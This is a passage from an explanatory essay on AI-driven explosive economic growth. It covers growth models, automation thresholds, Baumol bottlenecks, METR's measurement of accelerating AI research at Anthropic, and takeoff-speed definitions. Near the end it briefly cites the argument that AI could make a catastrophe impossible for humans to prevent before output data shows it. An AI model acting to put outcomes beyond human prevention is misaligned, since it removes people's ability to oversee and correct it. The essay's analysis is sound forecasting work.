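In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, guesses that the data fit an accelerating trend reasonably well, though he is far from confident. He thinks that if Garfinkel is right and they do not, Roodman's extrapolation would fail. The obvious replacement would be Hanson's, which also predicts a dramatic acceleration, though possibly not until the next century. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

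He argues that two other points would survive. Theoretical models in which technology could restart the feedback don't depend on ancient population figures, although they would lose some supporting evidence. Steady growth would also still be a poor description of history, because under either account the modern period is much shorter and faster than anything before it. A prediction of another acceleration would therefore not break with a long record of constant growth. Karnofsky thinks this second argument would be a bit weaker if it had to rely on separate modes.

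Garfinkel accepts much of this. If growth has jumped twice, he thinks a reasonable forecaster should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though he doesn't say when it would come. Counting in doublings, as Christiano prefers, gives a very rough idea of the timing. In Roodman's data, output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BC, or about eight times per jump, and between six and seven of those doublings have come since 1820.

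## Whether AI could restart the acceleration, and how abruptly

Counting doublings doesn't explain what would cause the next speed-up. The usual candidate is AI that can do human work. Since the demographic transition, extra output has made people richer rather than more numerous, but it could buy more AI workers. If some of those workers do research, their ideas raise output, which pays for more AI.

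Davidson illustrates this with an extreme case in which Google announces robots that can do any job for less than a person costs. Companies could then invest in extra workers just as they now invest in extra machines. Labour would again grow with output, so by default Davidson expects growth to start accelerating again.

Treating AI as capital instead of labour leads to the same conclusion. Extra laptops eventually add nothing to output, because nobody is left to use them. AI that also replaces the user removes that limit. In the models Davidson reviews, it is often enough that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large amount, can replace any worker, even if AI is not a perfect substitute for people.

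### Whether the loop can outrun harder research

Ideas are getting harder to find, so the restored loop has to be strong enough to overcome that. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how strong. In their model, output is

Y = A · K^r

where A is technology and K is everything the economy can build more of, including AI workers. If r is 1, doubling K doubles output. The economy spends part of its output on K and part on research. Growth then accelerates if

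1/β + r > 1

where β again measures how quickly research gets harder. With β at 3.1, r has to be above 0.68. Kremer's loop was hyperbolic under the same condition, with labour's exponent in place of r, and it just missed when land took a third of output. Modern economies depend much less on land. A second factory with a second workforce should produce about as much as the first, so r ought to be fairly close to 1.

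The acceleration would be gentler than the historical one. If r is 1, and doubling research spending doubles the pace of research, B is 1/(1 + β), or about 0.24. The growth rate would then double only after output had risen 17-fold. But it would start much higher, because companies can build AI workers far faster than families can raise children.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this effect could be enough even without any technological progress. They estimate that computing power equal to a human brain's costs roughly $15,000 at 2023 prices. If AI software used it as efficiently as a brain does, growth would exceed 30% a year in an economy that saved about 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, though, and at $150,000 per worker the economy would have to save everything it produced. Hardware prices were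 halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold error would delay the result by just over eight years. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, which many jobs need.

Davidson uses similar models to ask why growth stopped accelerating. He blames the demographic transition more than diminishing returns, because the models suggest that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, even as research got harder, if population had kept responding to output. If he is right, AI would restore the lost feedback from output to labor, but his answer depends on much the same estimates of β and r as the forecast does.

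### How much automation is enough

These arguments assume AI that can do almost every job. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if AI first automates research on AI itself. Its model divides innovation into sectors that help one another. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software research.

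Automating research strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector make research more productive in others, and eventually in the original sector too. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the feedback loops add up. Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If twice as many researchers eventually achieve 0.8 of another doubling, each round is smaller than the last and progress fades. But the researchers may also improve chips, and the extra output may pay for more chips. If that adds the equivalent of 0.3 doublings, each round is 1.1 times the size of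 the last, and growth accelerates.

In the simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The 5% is strikingly low, but full automation of software research is a much bigger requirement. People still direct that research, so the six years should not be counted from today. Bottlenecks prevent the singularity unless the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

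Models of this kind usually treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a smaller number of strong ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, taken literally, this means enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing. Only gains in efficiency resemble population growth. A feedback loop that made AI researchers more efficient but no more capable could therefore stall.

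### Tasks that stay slow

The economy also contains essential tasks that are hard to speed up. If AI makes everything cheap except nursing, people will spend much of their money on nursing, and further progress elsewhere will matter less and less. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much output could still rise. Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of everything except a fraction f of tasks, and people move into the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

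(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0 it can't do so at all.

| Share of tasks AI can't do | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 400-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 100-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 16-fold | 128-fold |

Estimates of σ for capital and labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, although they may not apply to individual tasks. Even the eightfold increase would mean average growth of 30% a year if it happened within eight years. A hundredfold increase could take 17 years and still mean growth that fast.

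The argument's main weakness is its assumption that AI input is unlimited. If AI adds only nine times the present input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. In 2023, all the world's computers together could have run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent workers. The increase also happens only once, and slow adoption or regulation could spread it over many decades. Even a 10,000-fold increase, spread over 80 years, is growth of about 12% a year.

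### Who buys the output, and how exact the numbers must be

Faster research might also fail to raise output much. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argues that production ultimately needs consumers. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but its customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help it make those. Even very rich people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, FAI expects that production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse.

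Demand for any one product runs out, but the objection holds only if demand runs out across the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that bringing everyone up to the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over, without any new products. New power stations and chip factories also count as output. The consumption argument therefore seems better at explaining an eventual slowdown than at ruling out a decade or two of very fast growth.

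FAI also argues that the forecast depends on exact parameter values. With technology fixed, growth eventually stops if r is slightly below 1, while output goes to infinity if r is slightly above 1. But once research responds to output, any r above 0.68 produces acceleration, so r doesn't need an exact value. Steady exponential growth has the stricter requirement. Davidson cites a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models produces it only when a parameter has exactly the right value.

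FAI's stronger point is that the 0.68 depends on research returns measured in an economy of human researchers. It predicts that those returns will fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. The threshold for r would then rise towards 1, and this mechanism would no longer produce acceleration. There is no direct evidence either way, because no economy has had a research workforce it could copy.

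FAI still expects AI to speed up growth, possibly dramatically, but only for a time. It relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity tends to rise by fixed amounts rather than fixed percentages. In his US data, the amount changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry.

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at above 10%, combining a more than 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI with a more than one-in-three chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They rate each of nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it, but several unlikely obstacles can together lower the probability substantially.

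Most economists are far more sceptical. In a survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year through 2100. The survey included twentieth-century growth rates but no information about advanced AI, so the answers reflect the experts' default assumptions more than their judgement of this argument. But some economists have considered AI specifically. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts forecasts of 30% growth a year with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over a decade.

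### Faster AI research, ordinary output growth

World output is still growing at about 3% a year, but AI research is speeding up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's team spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's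 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

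Evidence from Google DeepMind is less clear. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI assistance is replacing other sources of progress that have become harder to find.

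Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares how well straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves predict four measures of AI capability. Three show acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Two separate straight lines predict those three best. So far, that looks more like a single step up in pace than a feedback loop that keeps getting faster, though the early part of a loop could be hard to tell from a step.

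*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI that could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. METR's finding is good evidence of feedback, but it doesn't show that the feedback is this strong. The world economy could also take much longer to respond than a single lab. In 2021 Davidson took the lack of any sign of explosive growth in economic statistics as a reason to doubt it would happen within twenty years. That reasoning is weaker if the change begins in AI research, which is a small part of the economy.

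### What counts as a slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because an extremely powerful AI should come after a slightly worse one that should already be very valuable. Companies would use the earlier AI, and output would rise before the more powerful one arrived.

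A smooth hyperbola gives the same answer unless it is extremely steep. A doubling that ends τ years before the singularity takes (2^B − 1) · τ years. The four-year doubling therefore ends 4/(2^B − 1) years before the singularity, and the one-year doubling begins 2^B/(2^B − 1) years before it. The four-year doubling ends by the time the one-year doubling begins exactly when 2^B is at most 4, that is, when B is at most 2.

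| B | Years left when the four-year doubling ends | Years left when the one-year doubling begins | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 22.1 | 6.5 | slow |
| 0.55 | 8.6 | 3.2 | slow |
| 1.22 | 3.0 | 1.8 | slow |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | just slow |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | fast |

More than five years pass between the two doublings if B is 0.55, as Roodman estimates, and about 15 months if it is 1.22, as Kremer estimates. A fast takeoff requires a B of about 2, which is roughly seven standard errors above Kremer's estimate, so the uncertainty he reports is too small to allow one.

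By the same test, steady automation also wouldn't raise growth suddenly enough to count as fast. If AI takes over 1% of all tasks each year, the formula for tasks that stay slow becomes a hyperbola with B = 1 − σ, which can't exceed 1. With σ at 0.5, automation adds 2 percentage points to annual growth at the start and 20 when a tenth of the tasks remain, so much of the increase comes near the end.

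### How a jump could fail the test

These results assume that growth follows a smooth curve. In Hanson's model, the next growth mode might double output about every two weeks. If the new mode's output simply adds to the old economy's, its share rises from 1% to 99% in about six months, too fast for a four-year doubling. If the two modes blend as gradually as Hanson has them do for the arrival of industry, the change takes more than five years, but the economy still begins its first one-year doubling before completing a four-year one.

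AI Impacts applied the same test to slower economies by searching the historical record for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another in the several thousand years before that, and none since.

In the figures that Kremer used, world population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to only 7 million in 4000 BC, then doubles to 14 million in the next thousand years. The spread of farming would therefore count as a fast takeoff, while the industrial revolution would not. But these figures are among the least reliable in the record, and moving a few million people from one date to another could remove the jump. They make a fast takeoff easier to imagine, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is.

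### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that AI could make a catastrophe impossible for humans to prevent while world output is still growing at an ordinary rate. People usually ask about takeoff speed to learn how much warning they will get and whether several AI projects will be close rivals, and world output may be a poor guide to either.

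Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that slow tasks could hold down measured growth. If people insist on human teachers and therapists, measured output could grow modestly while chip production, energy use and military strength grow explosively.

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff requires each generation of AI to have time to raise output before a much better one replaces it. If companies take several years to adopt new systems while labs improve them within months, progress could be fairly gradual inside the labs and still produce a fast takeoff in output when adoption catches up. METR's findings at Anthropic make this concern more concrete, since AI research there has sped up far more than the world economy has.
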